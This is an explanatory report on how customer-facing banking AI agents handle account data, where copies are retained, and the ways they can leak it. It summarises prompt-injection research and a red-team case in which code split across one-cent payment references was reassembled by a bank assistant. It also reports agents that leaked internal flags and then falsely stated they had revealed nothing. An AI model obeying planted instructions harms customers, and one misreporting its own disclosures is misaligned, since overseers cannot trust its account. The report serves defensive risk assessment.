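# Bank confidentiality duties and customer-facing AI agents

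## What is a bank's AI agent, and where does customer data go when it answers?

A bank's AI agent is software that the bank offers its customers, built on a language model and able to read or change their records. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces a reply from the text it receives. Customers type or speak to the agent in the banking app, and it explains a payment, finds a statement or sets up a transfer.

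The rules that protect bank account records were written on the assumption that employees, suppliers or conventional programs would handle them. A language model does not fit easily into any of these categories. To answer a question about an account, it usually has to receive part of the account record as text, and the computers that process this text often belong to another company.

Customer information means anything that identifies a customer or reveals their dealings with the bank, including the fact that they have an account there. A disclosure occurs when the bank makes this information available to someone outside the bank or to the wrong customer, whether or not doing so is lawful. The model provider is the company that runs the language model a bank uses, which may not be the company that developed it. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs models that Anthropic developed.

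### From scripted chatbots to agents

A scripted chatbot matches the customer's words to a list of topics and returns an answer that a person wrote beforehand. Some also look up balances, but only by following steps that programmers wrote. Bank of America's 2018 assistant is of this older type. EMARKETER's *Starling Bank launches a Gemini-powered virtual assistant* treats it as the prototype of the modern banking assistant and finds that the technology changed only incrementally afterwards.

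A chatbot built on a language model writes new sentences, but it may still have no access to the customer's account. Fifth Third, a bank in Cincinnati, has kept its use of AI similarly limited. *Fifth Third injects AI into its mobile app* (Crosman, 2026) describes a navigational aid that helps customers reach what they need in fewer steps.

An agent also makes tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to another system, such as "list the last ten card payments". The model only writes the request, and the bank's software carries it out or refuses. For confidentiality, an agent's access to data matters more than its independence. Even an agent that can only read a year of payments handles a great deal of customer information. News coverage, however, tends to define agents by their independence. For example, Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*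 describes systems that plan, decide and execute tasks.

A customer's agent is AI software that the customer chooses and the bank does not supply. Large American banks let such software view accounts but not move money on its own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

### A question about 84 euros

A customer notices a card payment she does not recognise. She logs in to her bank's app and asks its AI agent, "What is this payment of 84 euros?" The answer does not reassure her, so she asks the agent to block the card.

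The customer logs in before the model is involved. European rules generally require strong customer authentication, which means she must prove her identity with two of three independent factors: knowledge (a password), possession (her phone) and inherence (her fingerprint). The bank's server then opens a session that carries her customer number. The model cannot recognise her itself, so the session links her later questions to her accounts.

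When the customer's question arrives, the bank's software assembles the prompt, the text that goes to the model. The prompt starts with the bank's system instructions, which set out what the agent may discuss, which tools it has and how to write a tool call. These instructions are the same for every customer, although a bank may add a first name or account type. The customer's question comes after them.

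The model cannot search the bank's ledger itself, so it first outputs a tool call, in effect "find card payments of 84.00 euros in the past month". In a careful design, the bank's software takes the customer number from the login session and ignores any customer number in the model's text, so a garbled tool call cannot reach another person's account. FF News reported that Lloyds Banking Group planned a more flexible method for its assistant, in which the system converts the customer's sentence into code that queries the transactions.

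How much data the model receives depends on how narrow the query is. A search by amount might return one line with the date, the merchant's registered name, the town and the last four digits of the card. A tool that can only list the last ten payments would also return nine unrelated ones, perhaps including a pharmacy purchase and a trade union subscription. The merchant's text also enters the prompt, which makes prompt injection possible, where a model follows instructions in text that it should treat as data.

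The model writes its reply from the retrieved line. The customer then asks for the block, and the model produces a second tool call, which, unlike the first, changes a record. The bank's software can hold such a call until she presses a button to confirm it.

Models keep nothing between requests (Microsoft describes those in Foundry, its hosting service, as stateless), so the software usually resends the whole conversation each time. The exchange about the 84 euros takes four requests, and each adds something new: her question, the search result, her instruction to block the card, and the result of the block. The last three requests all include the payment record.

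How long the copies last depends on the bank and the model provider. Starling, a British app-based bank, describes its practice in *How Starling uses AI*, and OpenAI publishes terms for businesses that call its models through its API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. Applied to the example, these sources give a fair idea of how long the copies are kept.

| Step | Customer information present | Who holds a copy | For how long |
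|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Customer number, device, time | Bank | The bank's own schedule for security records |
| System instructions | None, or a name and account type | Bank; model provider during processing | The bank sends them anew with each request |
| Retrieval of the payment | Date, amount, merchant, card digits | Bank's ledger; model provider, inside the prompt | Up to 24 hours in the provider's cache (OpenAI) |
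| Tool call to block the card | Card reference and the instruction | Bank's card system; model provider | The bank's record of the block; the same cache at the provider |
| Reply | Payment details in sentences | Bank; model provider | At least 30 days where the provider's response storage is on (OpenAI) |
| Transcript | The whole conversation | Bank | Life of the account plus six years (Starling Bank) |
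| Monitoring copy | Prompts, replies and labels derived from them | Model provider; often the bank too | Up to 30 days by default at the provider (OpenAI) |
| Memory for later chats | A summary or the full history | Bank, or model provider if it stores conversations | Until someone deletes it (OpenAI) |

The cache holds numbers that the provider computes from a prompt so that it does not have to process the same opening text twice. The agent's memory can instead hold notes about the customer, such as "did not recognise the 84 euro payment, blocked card". Such a note would help the agent next time, but it is also a new record that was not in the ledger.

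According to Starling's notice, an AI feature loses access to account data once it has finished the task, but the bank keeps a long-term record of how the customer used the feature.

Other companies can also receive customer data. Visa supplies an assistant that banks can offer under their own brand, so Visa may hold some of the data too. If a tool runs on an outside company's server, OpenAI's terms say that company's retention policy applies to the data sent there.

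### Where the model runs

A bank can run a model on its own machines. It needs a model it can license or download, plus the hardware and staff to run it, but no prompt has to leave the bank, and the bank holds every copy. Wells Fargo does this for one narrow task, using a small language model in its internal systems to detect personal data, according to VentureBeat's *Wells Fargo’s AI assistant just crossed 245 million interactions*. The bank's customer assistant also calls a larger model from Google.

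In the second arrangement, a dedicated cloud, a cloud company runs the model and the bank's stored data stay in the bank's own account there. Starling's assistant uses Google's Gemini in this way. Microsoft stores message history in the cloud customer's own account and gives OpenAI no access to prompts sent to the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. AWS keeps each model developer's models in a deployment account that the developer cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The term "dedicated" is slightly misleading because the model serves many cloud customers, though the bank usually has its own storage and access rules, and sometimes its own encryption keys.

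The third arrangement is a provider's shared service, such as OpenAI's own API. The bank sends its prompts to the provider's computers, and the routine monitoring copies stay there unless the bank has negotiated otherwise.

Data can be stored in one place and processed in another. OpenAI offers both storage and processing within a region covering the European Economic Area and Switzerland. For Britain and Singapore it offers only regional storage, so the model may process a prompt elsewhere. Its list of regions does not include Hong Kong. Microsoft's "Global" deployments can process prompts in any geography where the model is available, but stored data remain in the geography the customer chose.

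### What the providers keep

Under their business terms, OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft do not train on customer data by default. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* rules out training without the customer's permission or instruction, as do Microsoft's terms.

Retention varies much more, mostly because providers keep prompts to detect misuse. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, but keeps content its classifiers flag as violating its usage policy for up to two years, and the classification scores for up to seven. Google Cloud may store flagged prompts to its ordinary models for up to 90 days, but only for customers on its standard online terms; those with a negotiated master agreement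 are exempt by default. Microsoft may select a sample of prompts and replies for review when it detects signs of abuse, but approved customers can have the storage and human review switched off.

Many regulated companies have sought zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or replies after processing a request. OpenAI requires prior approval for this, and some features that store conversations still do so after approval. A company using Google Cloud has to turn off caching and avoid several other functions. A bank with a zero-retention contract can therefore still leave the customer's question about the 84 euros on a provider's disk if its settings are wrong.

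In June 2026 Anthropic made zero retention unavailable by default for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period on every platform that offers these models, including for organisations that previously had zero retention. Anthropic says it did this because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

Who holds the data still differs by platform. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and replies for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may review them, but does not share them with Anthropic. According to Google Cloud's documentation, customers of Claude Fable 5 must enable sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. A bank would want its contract to resolve that difference. It could also choose a less capable model such as Claude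 Opus 4.8, for which AWS retains nothing, since explaining a card payment is unlikely to need the strongest model on the market.

Both developers have since proposed to leave the monitoring copy with the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that automatically monitors logs and sends alerts to the customer's staff. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account under its own keys. Anthropic consulted a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks. One of them welcomed an arrangement in which "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys", and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* identifies him as Munish Kumar Sharma of Wells Fargo. Eligible customers receive zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until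 the system is ready for them.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, in which OpenAI's staff see the type of suspected misuse but not the text. Such systems determine who holds the log, but the log still exists, and the bank has one more store of customer conversations to protect.

### Removing names before the model sees them

A bank can also change what the model receives. In a 2025 interview with VentureBeat, Wells Fargo's chief information officer, Chintan Mehta, described such a design for the bank's assistant, Fargo. Software transcribes the customer's speech locally, and the bank's own systems replace identifying details with tokens, or placeholders, before Google's model receives the text. The model only identifies what the customer wants and what the request concerns, such as a savings account. The bank's systems then restore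 the details and handle the rest of the request.

In the running example, Google's model would receive someone's request for an explanation of a card payment of 84 euros. The bank's programs would find the payment, and the merchant's name would never leave the bank. The model would be less helpful, because without the record it could not point out that the unfamiliar merchant is the parent company of a shop the customer uses every month. Starling offers both designs in one app. In its Spending Intelligence feature, the AI interprets the question and the bank finds the answer without giving the AI access to the spending history. The newer Starling Assistant gets access to account and transaction data after the customer agrees.

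Mehta's interview is the main public evidence for the Wells Fargo design. In its article on responsible AI, Wells Fargo (2026) promises controls and human oversight in general terms but does not describe the filter. VentureBeat states that no sensitive data ever reach the model, but a detection program cannot easily guarantee this, because customers write names, addresses and illnesses in forms that nobody predicted. Berkeley Lab, an American research laboratory, gives guidance on the same technique and makes users responsible for testing that their filter works on their own data. Ally (2024) reported a similar approach, in which its engineers had built code to keep personally identifiable information away from any language model.

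### What banks had deployed by late 2026

In December 2025, Reuters found that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing to trial agents with retail customers. Starling launched first, in March 2026. According to Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026), its assistant can answer questions about past payments, set up savings goals with automatic transfers and organise bill payments. It needs the customer's confirmation for certain tasks, such as moving money into a savings "Space". Customers have to opt in. The bank extended the assistant to all business customers in August (Starling Bank, *Starling launches agentic AI assistant for business*, 2026).

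Wells Fargo's assistant, Fargo, helps customers pay bills, transfer funds and look up transactions, and it handled 245.4 million interactions in 2024. In the Netherlands, ABN AMRO's assistant, Anna, runs on Microsoft software, and Microsoft says it automates more than half of several million customer interactions a year. By contrast, the JPMorgan agents described in InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026) support the bank's own staff.

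J.D. Power found that so far only 28% of customers of national bank and credit card apps in the United States use a virtual assistant. It also found that satisfaction drops sharply when they try to dispute a charge or identify fraud, which is what the customer with the unexplained 84 euros is trying to do.

Four duties apply to the data in a customer's conversation with the agent. Bank secrecy, which comes from contract or statute, forbids the bank to reveal her affairs without her consent or another legal ground. Data protection law regulates each use of her personal data. In Europe and Britain, it distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Authentication rules require the bank to verify who is asking before it opens a record or moves money. Model risk management requires the bank to test,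 approve and monitor the models it relies on.

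## How can an agent give data to the wrong person?

A bank's agent can give customer information to the wrong person in six main ways. Two of them, impostors and prompt injection, involve an attacker, while the other four can happen in ordinary use. The table applies each to the customer who asks about the 84 euros.

| Route | In the running example | Who receives the data |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor persuades the agent | Her former partner picks up her unlocked phone and asks about her payments | The impostor |
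| Injected text redirects the agent | The reference on another payment contains an instruction, and the model follows it | The author of the text, if the agent can send data out |
| Retrieval returns the wrong record | The search for 84.00 euros finds another customer's payment | The customer who asked |
| Memory or cached text crosses sessions | The note about her blocked card turns up in a stranger's chat | Another customer |
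| Someone exposes a transcript | Her saved conversation ends up in a public help article | Anyone who reads it |
| The agent exceeds its permissions | To clear up one charge, the agent sends the merchant her full list of payments | The merchant |

### Prompt injection in banking tasks

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, with no reliable marker between them. The bank can tell the model to treat payment records only as data, but that rule is part of the same text. An attacker can type an instruction into the chat (direct injection) or plant it in an email, a document or a payment reference that the agent will read later (indirect injection). Anyone who can send the customer a payment, even one cent, can write a payment reference.

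The planted text can expose data only if the agent can also send data out. An agent that only explains payments and blocks cards replies to the customer alone. If it can also send emails or make transfers, the attacker can receive the data in an email or in the reference of a transfer.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulated environment that later researchers have often reused. Its banking part has 11 tools, 16 user tasks (such as paying a bill from a file) and 9 attacker goals (such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account). Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 of the benchmark's 629 security cases. Ordinary software checks what happened, because an injection might also fool a language model acting as judge.

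Across the whole benchmark, the 2024 models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attackers succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too.

AgentDojo did not test whether an agent would leak data it had already read while doing its job, which is the leak that matters most to a bank. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) added this test to the banking part of AgentDojo in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*. They planted instructions for a fictitious bank's agent to email the customer's details to an outside address. They paired each of the 16 tasks with four versions of these instructions and ran the 64 combinations on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4.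 An attack counted as successful if any of the requested data leaked.

Most models leaked data in about 20% of cases, and Llama 4 in 40%. When the attack asked only for a password, it failed on every model except Llama 4. When it asked for details such as the balance and address but not the password, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked them 93% of the time. Safety training probably taught the models to protect passwords, but bank secrecy also covers details such as the balance.

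The researchers then wrote 32 more banking tasks and ran all 48 on GPT-4o. In most task categories, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. The rate was higher for tasks about account information and authentication, and lower for transfers and for questions about transactions, such as the one about the 84 euros. These figures apply to an attacker who knows how the system retrieves its data, which an outsider often would not.

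### Injection tests on newer models

Gray Swan, a security company, worked with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes to test newer models in a public competition. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered coding, computer use and tools for fields such as finance. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

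A bank cannot use these percentages as its own leak rate. Many of the harmful actions did not involve personal data, and participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Still, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the competition, so participants were not running out of ideas.

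Newer models do better on some of these tests. Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In June, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. According to OpenAI's own figures from August, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect attacks 3.77% of the time. The indirect figure matters more for a bank, because strangers can write the payment references an agent reads.

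Reco, a software vendor, published a test case that closely resembles the banking problem. Its testers hid an instruction in a note inside a sales record, and Claude Fable 5 followed it and looked up an unrelated company's deals. The system instructions had told the model never to follow instructions found in records. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that a written rule can fail even with a recent model.

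### An impostor in the conversation

The customer has to log in first, so an impostor needs her unlocked phone or her login details. The risk is greater where the agent itself checks who is asking, as it might on a telephone line. The benchmark *τ-Knowledge* (2026) gives its agent a typical policy for this. Before discussing balances or transactions, the agent must match two of four details (date of birth, email, phone number and address), all of which a former partner probably knows.

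An impostor can also pretend that the customer has consented. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a simulated attacker who sent a fake consent message in the data subject's name, then cited it when asking for the data. The attack defeated simple rules that required consent, but it failed when the agent had to follow a fixed sequence of steps and check at each reply that the message came from the person's authenticated account.

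*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents respond to longer deception. The researchers gave 11 models control of simulated apps for payments, shopping and other parts of daily life. Another model, playing a relative or an official, tried to talk the agent into sending money or revealing sensitive information. On the 160 Chinese tasks, the attacker's success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On the 160 English tasks, which the researchers did not run on GPT-6, it ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%.

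No model checked even a third of the claims it could have verified. But the benchmark is deliberately harsh. In a quarter of the tasks the agent cannot check the story, and in another quarter an accomplice confirms it when the agent checks. The agents also work for a customer and read messages from outsiders, whereas a bank's agent mostly talks to people who have logged in. The results are therefore better evidence of how models behave under pressure than of how likely a banking app is to leak data.

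### When the search finds someone else

An agent that finds customers by name and postcode lacks the protection of a customer number taken from the login session.

An agent can mistake one customer for another with the same name and zip code. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated shop by adding such a customer to 87 customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark. The shop's search tool returned only the first match. When the added customer came first in the database, 13 models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations and revealed that customer's data in over 90%. Two of the newest Claude and GPT models, tested on 40 of the tasks, still changed the wrong account in about one in five conversations.

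A more careful model cannot solve this problem alone. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent is equally likely to act before asking a question whether the database has one match or two, if nothing it can read differs between the two cases. If the databases only look similar, the two probabilities can differ by at most the total-variation distance between the possible transcripts, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The newest models behaved well in a separate set of tasks where the search reported a second match. They always opened the second record and then never acted on the request.

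The researchers also compared ways to fix the search tool. When it returned both customers' full records, the agents often read both profiles and revealed the other customer's data in almost a third of conversations. When it partly hid the addresses, the agents named the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the eligible conversations because they asked the user to choose between the two addresses.

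The best version withheld both records until the user gave a street that matched one of them. It leaked nothing, and the agents completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. This design prevents leaks as long as the user is honest, but anyone else who knows the street would pass the check, so a real service still needs proper authentication.

### Memory and transcripts

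If the bank's software files the agent's note about a customer's blocked card under the wrong customer number, the note ends up in the prompt for another customer's conversation, and the model cannot detect the mistake. A faulty cache could also send one customer's saved reply to another.

Memory can also let an injection attack take effect later. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that when an agent handles several tasks without clearing its context, planted text could tell it to wait for a task that gives it the tools the attack needs. In the example, the agent might read the planted text while handling the 84 euro question and act on it a week later, when the customer asks it to email a statement. AgentDojo did not test this setting.

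Customer information in chat transcripts can leak when the bank reuses them. In the nearest experiment, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea asked agents to write public help articles from support records and internal notes. In the Korean institute's runs, two of the three models met every criterion for a correct article. One of these two met 96.7% of the safety criteria, but the other met only 58.3% because it left customer information in the public articles. A bank would run the same risk if its agent used old chats to draft a help page on unfamiliar card payments.

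### Leaks without an attacker

The help-article task was one of 12 everyday office and customer-service tasks in the institutes' study. None involved an injection attack, although one simulated customer was pushy. Each institute built its own version of the tasks and ran three unnamed large models ten times on each, for 720 runs in all. Only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, task set and institute.

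In one run of a refund task that Baek and colleagues describe in detail, the agent verified the customer's identity and noted that it must not reveal the internal risk flags on her profile. It then pasted an internal summary containing those flags into its reply, and afterwards recorded that it had not revealed them. In the running example, the customer might learn from such a reply that the bank had marked her account for possible fraud. That would expose the bank's internal information to the person it concerns, but the same mistake with a note about a joint account holder would be a disclosure of another customer's information.

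False assurances of this kind seem to be common. *AgentTell* (2026) tested web-browsing agents, which can reveal facts about a user through the pages they open. For instance, opening a guide for one subscription plan shows which plan the user has. The agents rarely revealed which bank the user had. In 34.5% of 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent told the user it had disclosed no personal details. The agent's own account may be wrong, so a bank investigating a possible leak needs the record of tool calls and messages.

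### A red-team test of banking assistants

The test that sounds closest to a real bank is *I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable* (Leal, 2026), by Milton Leal of TELUS Digital, an outsourcing company. Leal set up 24 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers as customer-service assistants for a bank, then ran automated attacks on them. The attacks succeeded between 1% and just over 64% of the time, depending on the model. Some replies began with a refusal and then gave the information anyway, so a bank that counts refusals would overestimate how safe its assistant is.

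Success appears to mean that the model produced something it should have withheld, but the article, published in Corporate Compliance Insights, gives no exact scoring rule. Its examples of such output are the weights in a credit score, internal eligibility rules and invented customer testimonials. Leal does not say whether the credit weights were in the models' instructions, and if the models made them up, producing them was not a leak.

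None of the examples involves a customer's record, and the article does not describe a login, an account database or a bank's own filters. "All exploitable" means at least one attack worked on each model. The study is good evidence that a model with banking instructions will sometimes break them, but it gives little indication of how often a deployed agent would show one customer's payments to another.

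### Why training does not bring the rate to zero

Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining harmful requests. This makes a leak less likely for requests that resemble the training examples, but it does not add a rule that always applies. An attacker can look for a form of request that the training did not cover. The model also usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and grant it the next time.

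He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B against simulated fraudsters, rewarding it for checking claims and penalizing it for dangerous actions. After training, the attackers' success rate on the Chinese tasks fell from 84.3% to 38.8%. When the attackers added prompt injection, the trained model failed in 51.3% of tasks.

Safety instructions in the prompt showed a similar weakness. They cut the success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, but when prompt injection was added, the rate was 45.0% with the instructions still in place.

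Repeated attempts also help attackers. VentureBeat reported the results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since replaced. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The leak rate therefore depends on the system as well as the model, so a bank cannot take it from the developer's report.

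By contrast, no wording in the chat can get past a customer number that the bank's own software adds to every search.

### What defences cost

A defence can also stop the agent from doing its job. Alizadeh and colleagues measured this for four defences on GPT-4o. Delimiters mark the text that tools return, and the model is told to ignore commands inside them. Prompt repetition repeats the customer's request to the model after each tool call. A detector scans tool results and halts the agent if it suspects an injection. A tool filter makes the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text.

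| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack (16 tasks) | Successful attacks (16 tasks) | Tasks completed without an attack (48 tasks) | Successful attacks (48 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 7.8% | 81.2% | 11.4% |
| Delimiters | 78.8% | 7.0% | 73.1% | 10.3% |
| Repeated prompt | 25.0% | 0% | 79.1% | 7.3% |
| Detector | 43.8% | 0% | 47.9% | 1.5% |
| Tool filter | 50.0% | 3.1% | 83.3% | 1.0% |

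The detector stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent then completed only about half as many tasks. The two attack success rates that were zero in the smaller test were above zero in the larger one. The smaller test had only 64 pairings, so the 7.8% success rate without a defence amounts to five successful attacks. A defence that failed 3% of the time would have no failures in a test of that size about one time in seven.

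The tool filter did best on the 48 tasks and didn't reduce the amount of work completed, although it had reduced it greatly on the original 16. It suits the question about the 84 euros because the agent needs only a search tool to answer it, and so couldn't email the result to anyone. It helps less when the customer asks the agent to email a statement to her accountant, because the attacker can use the same tools that task needs. Debenedetti and colleagues found this overlap in 17% of their test cases.

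Studies of web agents have found the same trade-off when the defence consists of instructions. In *CredLeakBench* (2026), cautious wording in the user's request generally reduced leaks of personal data but led agents to refuse more legitimate tasks. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that telling agents to use only the data they needed improved compliance, but the agents completed fewer tasks. They both finished the task and stayed within the user's permission in only 6 of 64 cases.

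## What breaches and failures are on record?

A limited search of English-language sources found no confirmed case of a bank's own language-model agent disclosing customer information, though it may have missed some. Agents with access to accounts are also new. Starling's, for example, had been running for only nine months by December 2026. The best-known legal case about a company's chatbot, Moffatt v. Air Canada, concerned wrong advice about fares rather than a leak.

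### Why a leak might not become public

If the agent shows the customer a stranger's payment when she asks about her 84 euros, she may close the chat and never mention it. Even if the bank finds out, it may not have to tell the public. American listed companies must report a cybersecurity incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days of deciding that it is material (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), and one exposed payment is very unlikely to matter to investors. State laws on notifying customers can apply to much smaller breaches, but they usually cover only certain kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers.

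Plaid, which connects bank accounts to other apps, took until April 2026 to discover a December 2024 leak that affected 294 people, according to Cyber Daily's *US fintech firm OpenAI is using for linking bank accounts to ChatGPT* (2026). Its public notice described the breach only as "inadvertent disclosure".

Lawsuits do not always reveal the cause of a breach, because a settlement can end the case before a court examines what went wrong. In March 2026 a Nebraska bank and a customer asked a court to approve a $2.4 million settlement over a 2023 breach of file-transfer software, according to Orrick's *Community bank reaches $2.4M agreement in 2023 data breach class action* (2026). Supervisors may know of more incidents, but American bank examiners' findings are confidential, and a bank generally cannot publish them without the agency's permission.

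### The nearest cases

Eight incidents come closest to a leak from a bank's agent. Two of them involve banks.

| Incident | Date | Data | Number affected | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | March 2023 | Chat titles, some payment details | 1.2% of paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window (payment details) | Software fault |
| Sage Copilot | January 2025 | Other companies' business information | "Very small number" of customers, according to Sage | No published explanation |
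| McHire | June 2025 | Job applicants' contact details and chats | About 64 million records within reach; researchers opened seven | Weak password and missing access check |
| Drift | August 2025 | Business contacts, support records, some passwords | Over 700 organisations, potentially | Stolen access tokens |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2026 | Emails labelled confidential | No figure given | Software fault |
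| Instagram support assistant | April–May 2026 | Contact details, private messages and other account data | Up to 20,225 people | Missing check on email addresses |
| Community Bank | May 2026 | Names, Social Security numbers, dates of birth | No figure in the company's filing | Employee used an unauthorised AI application |
| Unnamed business bank's assistant | July 2026 | The researchers' own email address | No known victims | Unsafe display of the model's replies, with prompt injection |

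### A flaw in a live banking assistant

The last case in the table is the only one that involves a bank's own agent. In *Banking AI XSS* (2026), the security company Positive Security describes testing the assistant of its own business bank, which it does not name. The assistant could read transactions and add payees. The bank's website displayed the assistant's replies without neutralising any HTML, the code that tells a browser how to build a page. Anyone who could get the right code into a reply could therefore run a program inside the customer's logged-in session. This is a long-known fault called cross-site scripting, or XSS.

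The researchers first typed the code themselves as the name of a new payee, then looked for ways a stranger could plant it. One was a PDF invoice with the code in white text on a white background. The invoice also contained a request to verify the payee's strange name, which made the assistant more likely to repeat the name in full.

The other way was through a payment reference. European payment references can hold at most 140 characters and cannot contain the angle brackets that HTML needs, so this attack would probably fail on an ordinary banking website. The researchers replaced the brackets with abbreviations, split the code between two one-cent payments, and told the model to join the parts and convert the abbreviations back, which it did.

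When the reply appeared, the browser loaded a program from an outside server. The program sent a request to the bank as the logged-in user and sent the result outside the bank. In the test it fetched only the researchers' own email address, but a real attacker could have requested much more data. Multi-factor authentication was the only remaining barrier to emptying the account.

The researchers tested only their own account. In the recorded payment test, their question to the assistant also repeated some of the planted instructions, so they did not show that the payments alone would have worked. They reported the flaw on 13 July 2026. The bank at first thought it affected only the user who typed the code, but fixed it two days later.

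The bank's existing filters blocked some versions of the code but missed others. The fix made the website treat every reply as plain text, which works whatever the model writes.

### Data that left through staff and suppliers

An employee of Community Bank, a subsidiary of the Pennsylvania company CB Financial Services, uploaded a file of customer data to an AI application that the bank had not approved, according to Tearsheet's *Why banks can’t policy their way out of shadow AI*. The employee was preparing a presentation and used a personal account on a personal device, although the bank offered an approved AI tool.

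The bank discovered the incident on 5 May 2026. Two days later its parent judged it material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data, according to CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The parent expected no material effect on its finances. Wilson Sonsini identifies this as the first such filing to result from unauthorised use of an AI tool. The company began notifying customers and contacted its regulators, and several law firms announced that they were investigating possible class actions.

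Community Bank said it contacted the vendor in time to keep the file out of any model's training, according to *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026). That prevented one kind of harm, but the file was disclosed as soon as it reached the vendor. A bank's agent may also send customer information to an outside company, but under terms the bank has agreed with the model provider. Community Bank had no such control over an employee's personal account.

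Attackers can also reach a bank's data by stealing access credentials from a supplier. Salesloft, which owns the sales chat assistant Drift, stored access tokens that let Drift into customers' other systems without a password. From 8 to 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from companies' Salesforce accounts, which hold customer records. Some companies reported that the affected support records included passwords, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (The Hacker News, 2025).

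The attackers did not need to talk to the Drift chat assistant. Two days after publishing their first findings, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) warned in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the theft went beyond Salesforce. They advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially compromised.

It is unclear whether any bank lost customer information in the Salesloft Drift token compromise. Toast, a payments company, said the attackers had retrieved contact details and support correspondence, according to *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*. Fenergo, a supplier to banks, said the incident might have affected its own Salesforce records, but that nobody had accessed data on the platforms its customers use. If a bank's agent uses a token that opens every customer's records,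 a thief who steals it can reach those records without going through the model or any safeguards in its instructions. The theft of a short-lived token that opens only the logged-in customer's records would do far less damage.

In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry logged in to McHire, the hiring chatbot that the software company Paradox.ai ran for McDonald's, using an old test account whose username and password were both "123456". They then found that changing the applicant number in a request opened another person's record, including the chat with the bot. Paradox.ai disabled the login the same day and said that the researchers had opened seven records. A bank's agent would also let one customer open another's record if its software accepted a customer number from the model's text instead of taking it from the login session.

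### Records that reached the wrong user

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library that it used to fetch stored user data. If someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could remain in a shared connection and go to the next person who used it. The fault may also have exposed subscribers' names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits of their cards. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline to fix the fault. Italy's data protection authority cited the breach when it ordered a temporary halt to the service at the end of the month.

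The language model did not contribute to this fault. A bank's own cache could fail in the same way.

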